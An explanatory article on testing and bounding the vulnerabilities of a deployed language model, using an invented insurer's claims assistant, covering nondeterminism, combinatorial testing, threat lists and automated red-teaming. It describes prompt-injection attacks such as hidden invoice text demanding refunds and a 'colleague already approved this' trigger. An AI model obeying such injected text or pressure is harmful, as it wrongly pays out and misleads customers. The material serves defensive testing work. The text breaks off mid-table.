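# Listing and bounding the vulnerabilities of a deployed language model

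## The deployer's position and the terms used

Vulnerability assessment of a language model means finding out how the model can fail, and how often it will, once people depend on it. A language model is a computer program that continues text. A few companies train the most capable models at great expense, and far more organisations build products on models they did not train. A *provider* is a company that trains a model, serves it to others, or both. A *deployer* is an organisation that puts someone else's model into a product or service. A deployer usually sees only the model's inputs and outputs, yet it has to decide whether the product is safe to launch and, later, to keep running.

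The deployer in this example is a fictional insurer, and all its figures are invented. It runs a claims assistant on a third party's model, which it reaches through an API (an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's). The assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. It has three tools, which are functions in the insurer's own software that the model can call by producing a formatted request. One looks up a customer's insurance contract, one reads a document the customer has uploaded, and one issues a refund of up to $50. Here, *policy* means the stated rule that separates forbidden outputs and actions from permitted ones, and *contract* means the document a customer buys. The insurer's policy forbids the assistant to tell a customer that a claim is approved, since only a human adjuster can approve one, or to issue a refund that the contract does not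 support.

### Why the same input can pass and then fail

A model's behaviour comes from its *weights*, typically billions of numbers that the provider adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The insurer receives the model pretrained, with its weights fixed. Conversations with customers do not change the weights, so every customer uses the same model unless the provider replaces it.

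Text enters and leaves the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The customer's latest message is only part of what enters. Everything else is the *context*: the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), the earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls. From all of this the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual next step, in which software converts the scores $z_i$ into probabilities at a setting $T$, the *temperature*:

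$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token.

The *elicitation probability* of a fixed input is the chance that it produces a forbidden output in a single sample. Because sampling is random, one passing test is weak evidence about this probability. In an invented example, the assistant has produced "Your claim is", and only two continuations are likely: "under", on the way to "under review", and "approved", which breaks the policy. If the logit of "under" is higher by 4, then at $T=1$ the forbidden token has probability $1/(1+e^4)$, or about 1.8%. A tester who tries this input once will almost certainly see a pass, but if a thousand customers reach the same position, about 18 of them will read that their claim is approved. Halving the temperature cuts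 the probability to about 1 in 3,000. At $T=0$ the software always takes the top-scoring token, so in theory the failure disappears.

Real services can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences come from rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions affects the total, and a server that processes many customers' requests together changes that order as the batch size changes. One customer's answer can therefore depend on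 how busy the server is. With software that keeps the order constant, all 1,000 completions were identical, but in a separate speed test on a smaller model, even an improved version of that software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

The difference between "Queens" and "New York City" is harmless, and it arose from a single prompt. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that such noise significantly affects tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but has a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. So a forbidden token with a probability of 1.8% appears almost entirely because of random sampling. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that models that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer are more susceptible to this noise, since small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to a different line of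 reasoning.

### What the deployer controls

The insurer writes the system prompt. It decides which tools the model has and what each will accept, so the refund tool can reject a request for $500 whatever the model produces. It can add *guardrails*, components outside the model that check inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. It also decides whether anyone on the web can use the assistant or only customers who have logged in.

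The deployer controls neither the weights nor the training data. For some years, API customers could come closest to altering a closed model through fine-tuning, in which the provider trains a copy further on the customer's own examples. This option is becoming less available. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, developers on OpenAI's forum discussed its closure, and one noted that ordinary supervised fine-tuning was available only for variants of GPT-4.1, by then an old model. The deployer may not be able to set the temperature either. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed that setting from the API version dated October 21, 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error.

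The deployer also doesn't decide how long a model stays available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. On November 23, 2026, it told customers using Claude Opus 4.5 that they could use the model until January 22, 2027. Providers can also withdraw supporting services. In June 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down its hosted dashboard for running evaluations at the end of November.

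Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes that providers had not disclosed. They queried 189 endpoints (an endpoint is an address at which a provider serves one model) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected undisclosed changes. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, where a user might expect the most stability. They flagged none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The suspected changes remain unconfirmed because the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. When the researchers asked providers about changes they had flagged earlier, two declined to share details and two others did not reply.

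This division of control limits what any deployer's assessment can establish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They also call for assessments of particular deployments alongside audits of the developer. An auditor who examined only the model would not learn, for example, that the insurer had connected it to a refund tool.

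The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page in May 2026, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority outside private life. The insurer would probably be both, and also a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a firm that integrates an AI model into a system.

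### Why there is seldom a line of code to fix

A programmer who learns of a flaw in ordinary software can often trace it to a particular line, rewrite that line, and add a test so that the flaw does not return. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the example of SQL injection to explain why this fails for language models. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form, for example in the name field, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the name to the database separately, as data, so that the database engine can never treat it as a command.

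In *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions in material that the model is given as data. For example, a customer might upload a repair invoice that contains, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to issue the maximum refund. The model has no separate channel for data, so it receives the system prompt and the invoice as one sequence of tokens and only predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises designers to treat the model as "inherently confusable" and to limit what a confused model can do.

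Failures without an attacker are no easier to patch. The model's weights together produce the sentence "Your claim is approved" in certain contexts, so there is no line of code to correct. Retraining is imprecise even for the provider, because fine-tuning typically changes all of a model's weights and, as Chauvin and colleagues note, fine-tuning in one domain affects outputs in others. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) also point out, in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, that a system already in use has to be corrected faster than full retraining allows. The insurer is left with measures around the model. It can forbid talk of approval in the system prompt, which might reduce the 1.8% to 0.1% (invented figures again) but does not remove the token from the vocabulary. It can also check the output before the customer sees it.

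### Failure cases, failure modes and vulnerabilities

A *failure case* is one input, in one context, on which the model produced an output the policy forbids. Somebody or something has to make that decision, and the *judge* is whoever or whatever does: a person, a program or another model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, define the idea formally for questions with a right answer. For a test input $x$, with model output $f_\theta(x)$ and reference answer $y^\star(x)$, a verifier $V$ returns 1 if the output is correct, and

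$$\mathbb{I}_{\text{fail}}(x) = \mathbb{1}\left[V(f_\theta(x),\, y^\star(x)) = 0\right]$$

marks a failure. A claims conversation rarely has one right answer, so there the policy replaces the reference answer and the judge replaces the verifier. The formula also treats the model as if it had one output per input. With random sampling the same $x$ can come out as a failure on Monday and a pass on Tuesday, which is why the elicitation probability is the more informative quantity.

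A *failure mode* is a group of failure cases that share a cause or pattern. Huang and colleagues insist that cases should be grouped by how the model fails, not by the topic of the input. For example, a question about a burst pipe and one about a stolen bicycle belong to the same mode if the assistant announces an approval in both because the customer wrote "your colleague already approved this". Two questions about burst pipes can belong to different modes if the model fails on them in different ways.

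A *vulnerability* is a failure mode that someone can bring about on purpose, or that ordinary use can set off with harmful effect. The "colleague" mode is a vulnerability because anyone can type the sentence that causes it, but an occasional lapse from the insurer's house style is not, even if the policy forbids it. *Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail before others do, and it is largely a search for vulnerabilities. The hardest vulnerabilities to find depend on a *trigger*, a feature of the input that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show.

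### How much a tester can see

Brundage and colleagues define three levels of access. With *black-box access*, a tester sends inputs and sees outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internals, such as token probabilities or the model's intermediate reasoning. *White-box access* includes the weights and all the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an output. Brundage and colleagues also include the training data. Chauvin and colleagues use the terms differently, calling their own method black-box although it needs token probabilities.

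Many deployers cannot get even token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach, or 23%, returned probabilities on request, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the API's error message that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", though the developer did get some from GPT-5.1.

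According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a developer's internal teams typically have white-box access to a model, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and independent researchers and users have black-box access. A deployer using an ordinary API also has black-box access, but it can see everything around the model, including the system prompt, every tool call and the logs of real conversations, which no outside researcher has. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines chooses the version and can examine the weights for behaviour that no query has triggered, although the provider usually keeps the training data.

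### Lists, rates and worst cases

Testing can produce a list of failure modes, with examples that engineers can act on, or a bound on the failure rate, which is a claim that at most some fraction of conversations will break the policy. Neither can be derived from the other. If the insurer's testers find 40 failure modes, that doesn't show whether customers run into them daily or never. If a reviewer finds 20 failures in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, that suggests roughly 2,000 a month across the whole service but doesn't explain why they happen. Testing every possible input would provide both the list and the bound, but there are far too many inputs to test.

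A rate is always a rate over some mix of inputs. The *deployment distribution* is the mix that arrives in real use, and the *test distribution* is the mix that testers try. Let $x$ now stand for an input together with its context, $p(x)$ for its elicitation probability, and $D(x)$ for its share of real traffic. The average failure rate in ordinary use is

$$\mu = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

A *clean result* is a test run with no observed failures. It is evidence about this average only to the extent that the test distribution resembles $D$. Vadlamani and colleagues give two reasons to expect the distributions to differ: users adapt to the system, and new uses appear after launch.

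An attacker does not draw inputs from $D$. If $A$ is the set of inputs an attacker can submit, the quantity that matters under attack is

$$p_{\max} = \max_{x \in A} p(x)$$

and it can be large while $\mu$ is tiny. Say that a certain hidden text in an uploaded invoice wins an undeserved refund three times in ten, and that by pure accident such text turns up in one conversation in ten million. In ordinary use this vulnerability costs the insurer one refund about every three years. Someone who discovers the text and submits it 1,000 times collects around 300 refunds, worth up to $15,000. If the text then circulates online, it becomes part of the deployment distribution, and the old average no longer holds.

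The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so probability alone is not enough to assess risk. To judge severity under attack, David C suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. On that assumption, the insurer's refund tool, with its $50 limit, may be less serious than a lookup tool that opens any customer's contract given only its number. The lookup tool would expose every customer's contract, even if the model rarely misuses it in ordinary conversation.

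## Dividing the space of inputs and contexts into tests

A rough count shows why nobody can test every input to a language model. Suppose its vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens. A message of 100 tokens, about a short paragraph, has 100,000 choices at each position, so the number of possible messages is

$$100{,}000^{100} = (10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}$$

A machine that tried a billion billion messages a second for a billion years would try about $3 \times 10^{34}$ of them. Most messages are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, $10^{100}$ messages would remain. The context multiplies the number of possible inputs further, since any of the $10^{25{,}000}$ possible uploaded documents of 5,000 tokens could accompany any message.

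Testers of ordinary software face a smaller version of this problem and deal with it by sorting inputs into classes. Lecture slides from Korea University (2026) describe the usual method, *equivalence partitioning*. A program should behave the same way for every input in a class, so one test can stand for the whole class. This works well for the insurer's refund tool. Requests for $51 and $500 both reach the line of code that rejects anything above $50, so testing one is nearly as good as testing both.

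The model has no such line. A tester might put "Has my claim been approved?" and "So it's gone through, right?" in one class because they mean the same thing, but the classes come from the tester's description of the inputs, and the model may divide the inputs quite differently. Sorting inputs is still worthwhile because it makes testers try situations they would otherwise not think of. But a pass is much weaker evidence about the rest of the class than it would be for the refund tool.

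### From assets to context factors

A test plan can start from what the deployer stands to lose. For the insurer, this is refund money, customers' contracts, and the statements the assistant makes in the insurer's name. For each, the insurer writes down the event its policy forbids and how a judge would recognise it. A refund leaves an entry in the tool's log, so a program can check it against the contract. A hint such as "you should be fine" is harder to check, so a person or another model has to decide whether it amounts to announcing an approval.

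*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives a fuller starting list, drawn from published research and from work on an assistant in a clinical research product. Its six categories of risk are factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability when something changes, and adversarial misuse. Zhou matches each category with particular kinds of test. For privacy, the tester plants invented names and record numbers in the system and tries to make the assistant reveal them, so that a program can detect any leak. For bias, the tester writes pairs of prompts that differ only in one detail, such as the person's age or gender. The insurer could borrow both methods, for example by adding a fictional customer's contract to a test database and asking for it while logged in as someone else.

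The next step is to list the features of the context that might change how the model behaves, and to give each a few values. The insurer's plan might look like this (all of it invented):

| Factor | Four values |
|---|---|
| Language | English; Spanish; Vietnamese; a mixture |
| User | the customer; a relative; a repair firm; someone not logged in |
| Uploaded document | none; ordinary invoice; unreadable photo; invoice with hidden instructions |
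| Contract lookup | found; lapsed; not found; tool error |
| State of the claim | not filed; under review; approved; refused |
| Conversation so far | first message; 2–5 turns; 6–20 turns; over 20 turns |
| Request | claim status; refund; explanation of cover; complaint |
| Pressure on the assistant | none; anger; urgency; "your colleague already approved this" |

Some combinations may be impossible. If the upload button appears only after the customer's first message, no document can accompany that message. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) defines test sets that leave out forbidden combinations and still cover every permitted one. The insurer should be sparing with exclusions, though. The lookup tool is supposed to refuse anyone who has not logged in, but the insurer should still test the combination "not logged in" and "contract found", because excluding it would mean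 assuming that the refusal works.

### Covering every pair of values

With no exclusions, eight factors with four values each give $4^8 = 65{,}536$ combinations. The insurer could run them all, since its assistant handles about fifteen times as many conversations every month. Judging the results is harder, because a human reviewer spending two minutes on each conversation would need nearly 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

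*Combinatorial testing* shrinks the plan by betting that most failures depend on only a few factors at once. Take just three factors with two values each. There are eight combinations, but these four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Test | Language | Document | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | none | short |
| 2 | English | invoice | long |
| 3 | Spanish | none | long |
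| 4 | Spanish | invoice | short |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. If the assistant fails whenever a conversation of any length is in Spanish and includes an invoice, test 4 can expose the failure. Testers call such a table a *covering array*. In a *t-way* covering array, every combination of values of any $t$ factors appears in at least one test.

The insurer's eight factors form 28 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs of values:

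$$\binom{8}{2} \times 4^2 = 28 \times 16 = 448$$

Each test fixes a value for every factor, so it covers 28 of the 448 pairs, and covering them all takes at least $448/28 = 16$ tests. There are $\binom{8}{3} \times 4^3 = 3{,}584$ triples, and each test covers 56 of them, so covering every triple takes at least $3{,}584/56 = 64$ tests.

Sixteen tests would suffice only if no pair ever appeared twice. That is possible with up to five four-valued factors but not with eight. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, put the true minimum for eight factors at 21 or 22. An array of 22 tests exists, so the insurer can cover every pair with 22 conversations. For larger combinations the gap between the simple minimum and a real array grows, as the sizes listed by Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*,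 show:

| Factors combined ($t$) | Combinations to cover | Simple minimum ($4^t$) | Best array known in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 448 | 16 | 22 |
| 3 | 3,584 | 64 | 88 |
| 4 | 17,920 | 256 | 508 |
| 5 | 57,344 | 1,024 | 2,044 |
| 6 | 114,688 | 4,096 | 7,225 |

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several programs that generate these arrays, including ACTS and PICT, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes tables of ready-made ones.

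A deployer that already has tests can instead count the combinations they cover. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* reports this coverage for test suites that engineers designed by conventional methods. One suite for spacecraft control software covered 94% of pairs, 83% of triples and 67% of four-way combinations. The insurer could count the pairs covered by its old test conversations and write new ones only for the missing pairs.

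### Whether a few factors are enough

For ordinary software, this assumption has good support. According to NIST, one or two factors triggered most of the failures studied across a range of applications, and progressively fewer involved three or more. Kacker and Kuhn add in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that nobody has reported a failure that needed more than six. On this evidence, NIST calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason. For the insurer, that would mean 508 to 7,225 tests.

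It isn't clear that the pattern carries over to language models. Kacker and Kuhn explain it by the branch conditions in code. If a rule applies only when a contract has lapsed and the amount exceeds $50, a mistake in that rule shows up only when both conditions hold. Few rules combine many conditions, so few failures depend on many factors. A language model has no such written conditions and computes its output from all the tokens together. Its failures might still depend on only two or three factors, but Kacker and Kuhn's explanation gives no reason to expect that. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, treats the pattern as an assumption of the method and points out that existing combinatorial tests of such systems aim for diverse inputs and do not model how factors interact. The attack experiments in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) give some evidence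 that interactions matter. Combinations of scenarios chosen for how they interact generally worked better than combinations chosen by adding up each scenario's separate effect.

Direct tests of the method on language models are few and small. In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, Garn and colleagues (2023) treated each word of a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as the values. They then used a pairwise array to generate rewordings and checked whether a model handled them consistently.

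Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared a small array with exhaustive testing in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, multiple-choice questions with the four answers in different orders. From the 24 possible orders, they chose six that together place any three answers in every possible order relative to one another, and flagged a question if any of the six changed the model's original answer. They flagged 98% of algebra questions and 21% of marketing questions, even though the model had originally answered 88% of the marketing questions correctly.

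In four subjects they also ran all 23 alternative orders. The six orders caught 78% of the questions that the full set flagged in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science, 90% in business ethics and 100% in algebra. Those are high shares for about a quarter of the tests, but the perfect score in algebra means little. The model got only 21% of the algebra questions right, slightly worse than guessing among four answers, and a model that guesses at random will contradict itself under almost any set of six tests. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found that the model sometimes changed its answer even when the order stayed the same, so some of the flagged questions may reflect random sampling rather than sensitivity to order. The experiment also varied only the order of four answers, which is much simpler than varying eight factors in a conversation with tools.

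### What a covering array misses

The most obvious gap is any failure that needs more factors than the array covers. In the small example above, no test combines Spanish, an invoice and a long conversation, so all four tests would pass if the assistant failed only when those three came together. The insurer's 22 tests contain at most $22 \times 56 = 1{,}232$ of the 3,584 possible triples, about a third, and at most 9% of the four-way combinations. The 88-test array covers every triple but still leaves about two-thirds of the four-way combinations untried.

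A larger gap comes from the variation within each value. A line of the plan might read "Spanish, a relative, invoice with hidden instructions, lapsed contract, over 20 turns", but somebody still has to write that conversation, and there are endless ways to do it. The hidden instruction alone could be a polite request, a forged message from the insurer or a line of computer code, and all of these are one value in the plan. Even a small change of wording can change the result. Testing all 65,536 combinations with one conversation each would therefore cover only one of a huge number of possible conversations for each combination.

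*RACC* (2026) proposes measuring coverage inside the model instead. It identifies safety-related features in the model's internal representations, then counts, among other things, how many pairs of them a test suite has activated together. This could show that two differently worded tests exercise much the same part of the model, which a table of factors cannot. But it requires white-box access, so the insurer could not use it through an ordinary API.

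Covering arrays were designed for programs that give the same output every time, so one appearance of each combination was enough. A language model's output is randomly sampled, so a single pass may be luck. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest requiring each combination to appear several times. They don't specify the number, which depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), which used an automated search to attack agents built on GPT-4o-mini, found an eightfold spread in outcomes between random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices). It concluded that comparisons based on a single seed are unreliable.

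The insurer can repeat a test with the same words to learn about the elicitation probability of that one input. Rewording the conversation each time explores more of the space and lets the insurer learn about the average probability over the wordings its testers think of, but it then can't tell whether a single failure was due to the new wording or to chance. It may be sensible to vary the wording first, then rerun any failed conversation unchanged.

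The results also do not give a failure rate for real traffic, because a covering array includes about as many tests in Vietnamese as in English, and about as many with hidden instructions as with ordinary invoices. If 2 of the 22 tests fail, that does not mean 9% of real conversations will.

### Public lists of weaknesses

The insurer's plan includes the value "invoice with hidden instructions" only because someone already knew about prompt injection. Public lists are an easy way to learn about such problems. Three of the best-known lists come from security organisations, and they cover different things.

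OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. Its 2025 edition ranks risks in products built on language models, with prompt injection first. Other entries include disclosure of sensitive information, misinformation, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, which includes misuse of tools.

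ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, such as gaining access or stealing data. It illustrates them with case studies. The 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* is a taxonomy intended to provide a common vocabulary. It sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: to make the system unavailable, corrupt its outputs, extract private information, or put the system to a use its owner forbids.

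The differences show up when the insurer tries to place two of its own failures:

| List | Hidden text in an invoice wins a refund | The assistant tells an honest customer, by chance, that a claim is approved |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | prompt injection; excessive agency | misinformation |
| ATLAS | indirect prompt injection | no natural place, since nobody is attacking |
| NIST taxonomy | indirect prompt injection, against integrity | no natural place, since nobody is attacking |
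| Zhou | privacy and security; adversarial misuse | factual errors |

A deployer that relied only on ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy would describe its attackers well but could overlook the failure that ordinary customers are most likely to encounter. For a small team, OWASP's list is probably the best first check, because its entries describe products rather than attacks. ATLAS is more useful once the team wants to trace how an attacker would get from an uploaded invoice to another customer's contract.

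A tester can work through every entry on a list without covering the space of inputs. An entry such as "prompt injection" includes an unlimited set of inputs, and a tester can tick it off after trying one. If the insurer writes 50 tests for each of OWASP's ten entries and all 500 pass, it can report that it has tested all ten entries, but it has tried only 500 inputs. That result doesn't show how much of the space remains untested, because nobody knows how large each entry is or how many weaknesses have no entry. The entries also overlap. Zhou notes that one incident often falls into several categories, so the number of categories tested is not the number of separate problems tested.

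Lists also lag behind new attacks, because people compile them largely from attacks and incidents already noticed, mostly in other organisations' products. They are general by design, while the insurer's most important rule, that only a human adjuster may approve a claim, is specific to its business. A tester could cover every entry on all three security lists without typing "your colleague already approved this". The insurer's plan includes that sentence because, in this example, someone had already found it. Testers still have to search for the other sentences that work as well, which are not yet in the plan.

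## Searching for failures and grouping them into modes

A search for other sentences that work as well as "your colleague already approved this" begins with *seeds*, inputs used as starting points. People or another model write new inputs based on the seeds, the assistant responds, and a judge marks each response as a failure or a pass. The results guide the next round of inputs. When the budget runs out, the testers sort the failure cases into modes.

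### Seeds and instructions

The insurer could use the 22 conversations from its covering array and any customer complaints as seeds. The choice of seeds can greatly affect how many vulnerabilities a search finds. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a program that starts from selected prompts, has a language model write variants, and keeps those that cause worse failures or differ from earlier ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it found 47 vulnerabilities across six categories. With random seeds it found 35, and without the seed-collection step it found 28, in only four categories.

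The people or models that write new inputs also need instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to detailed lists of harms. They then had a model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, and used each version to generate attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%). Whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original sets of instructions it came from, so other differences between those sets may explain part of these gaps.

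Feffer and colleagues varied the kind of harm named in the instructions. Switching the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for switching to a different target model. If the insurer asks its testers to look only for false approvals and they find few bad refunds, that is weak evidence that bad refunds are rare.

### How ProbeLLM chooses the next test

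A tester with a fixed budget has to divide it between known weak points and regions nobody has tried. Huang and colleagues designed a program, ProbeLLM, to make this choice automatically. It starts with benchmark questions that the target model gets wrong and uses them to grow two trees of new questions, called Macro and Micro.

The Macro tree explores new regions. ProbeLLM clusters the questions it has already tried, picks a typical one from each cluster, and prompts a generator model for a question on a topic different from all of them. In the Micro tree, the generator makes small changes to a known question, such as replacing a name, to test whether the failure recurs. If each variant independently has at least a 20% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten variants fails is at least $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.

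ProbeLLM uses the same rule to choose between the trees and then to choose a question within a tree. It gives each option $v$ a score and takes the highest:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here $N(v)$ is the number of tests that have already branched from $v$, $E(v)$ is how many of those failed, and $N(u)$ is the number that have branched from its parent $u$. The first term is large where failures are common, and the second is large where there have been few tests. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term.

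Suppose the insurer has run 20 tests in which the customer claims an earlier approval, and 10 failed. It has also run 4 tests with lapsed contracts, and 1 failed (invented figures). With $\beta = 1$ the scores are 0.90 and 1.14, so the next test involves a lapsed contract. If the next few of those pass, their score drops and the search returns to claims of earlier approval. With $\beta = 0.2$ the scores are 0.58 and 0.43, so the search keeps testing claims of earlier approval, the weakness already found.

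Huang and colleagues argue mathematically that, with enough tests, this rule approaches the highest achievable failure rate. But a search could reach a high failure rate by asking endless variants of one difficult question, which isn't quite what a deployer wants from a catalogue. The Macro tree is meant to prevent this repetition.

ProbeLLM works only with questions that have a checkable answer. The generator can run code and search the web to establish the answer, and a judge model compares the target's response with it. The insurer could use this method for refunds but not for hints of approval, which are the kind of open-ended case that Huang and colleagues leave to future work.

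### From failure cases to modes

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) found that topic alone is a poor guide for grouping failures. When it applied a standard topic-clustering program to explanations of failures, the program merged missing steps, wrong actions and actions in the wrong order into generic groups about planning.

To avoid this, ProbeLLM has a model describe how each answer went wrong and adds that description to the question. It converts the combined text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering program then looks for dense groups and sets isolated cases aside as noise. For each group, a model reads a few typical failures and writes a description of the mode. It also reads failures from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered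 correctly. These pairs help show where the mode stops. For example, the insurer's assistant might give in when a customer cites a "colleague" but not when the customer cites a neighbour.

Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with two earlier automated methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024:

| Method | Questions answered wrongly, across five benchmarks | Cases that fitted no cluster |
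|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | 71–90% | 37% |
| AutoDetect | 38–67% | 61% |
| PAIR | 35–46% | 77% |

The comparison with PAIR favours ProbeLLM because PAIR is designed to make attacks succeed, not to survey failures. Huang and colleagues say they include it only as a reference point. The comparison with ordinary benchmarks is more relevant to cataloguing failures. For the same Llama model, failures from existing benchmarks formed 4 clusters of about 60 cases each, while a similar total from ProbeLLM formed 19 clusters of about 13.

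Five people also checked samples of ProbeLLM's output. They agreed with all of the judge's decisions they reviewed, but accepted only about 94% of the reference answers as correct. Wrong reference answers matter more for strong models, which have fewer real failures. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of ProbeLLM's questions on average, so if 6% of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for up to about a fifth of its apparent failures. None of these results shows what share of a model's failure modes the search found. Testers can measure that only on a model with failures they planted.

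### What people and programs each find

Wei and colleagues gave their program and three human experts the same number of queries. The program found 47 vulnerabilities, including five in a category called chain-of-thought manipulation. The experts found 12, none of them in that category. But the study's design favours the program. Wei and colleagues chose the six categories, wrote separate instructions for the generator in each one, and built the detector that guided the search. If an expert noticed a problem outside the six categories, it would not be counted. The program can also send thousands of queries with little effort, while a person thinks between attempts, so giving both the same number does not equalise effort. When Wei and colleagues removed the requirement to cover every category, the program still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two categories.

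Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied far more people, analysing 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges hosted by the security company Dreadnode. Software confirmed each solution, which left little room for judge error. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. However, the two groups did not have matched budgets, and the researchers identified automation partly by request count, labelling any session with over 1,000 requests as automated. Only 2% of individual submissions succeeded, so people who made more attempts would probably have solved more challenges anyway. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, successful users working by hand were about five times faster. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that human attackers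 range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced, so the average person is a poor benchmark.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that programs search a fixed list of harms better than people do, but argues that they cannot identify harms missing from it. As a test, Gaikwad sent 75 harmful requests in English to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and none produced an unsafe response. Machine translations of the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe responses out of 375. Some of these may be due to errors in translation or automated judging, since no native speaker checked the responses.

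Software did nearly all the work in that test once a person had decided to look beyond English. A capable model might also have suggested other languages if asked, and ProbeLLM's Macro search is designed to move beyond its starting topics. Gaps in the written policy are harder to overcome. If the insurer's rule forbids only the word "approved", a program can search for weeks without reporting "you can go ahead and book the repairs". A claims adjuster would recognise at once that a customer will take this as an approval.

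*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that automation widens coverage but lacks the context needed to identify real-world harms. Yet specialists may rarely take part. None of the 22 red-teaming researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. The insurer would do well to have its adjusters propose situations and refine the policy, then use a program to produce variations.

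### When the judge is wrong

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers then applied eight automated judges to identical responses from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Wan also labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand and counted 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%. The simplest judge looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any response without one as a success:

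| | Wan: success | Wan: no success |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 41 | 27 |
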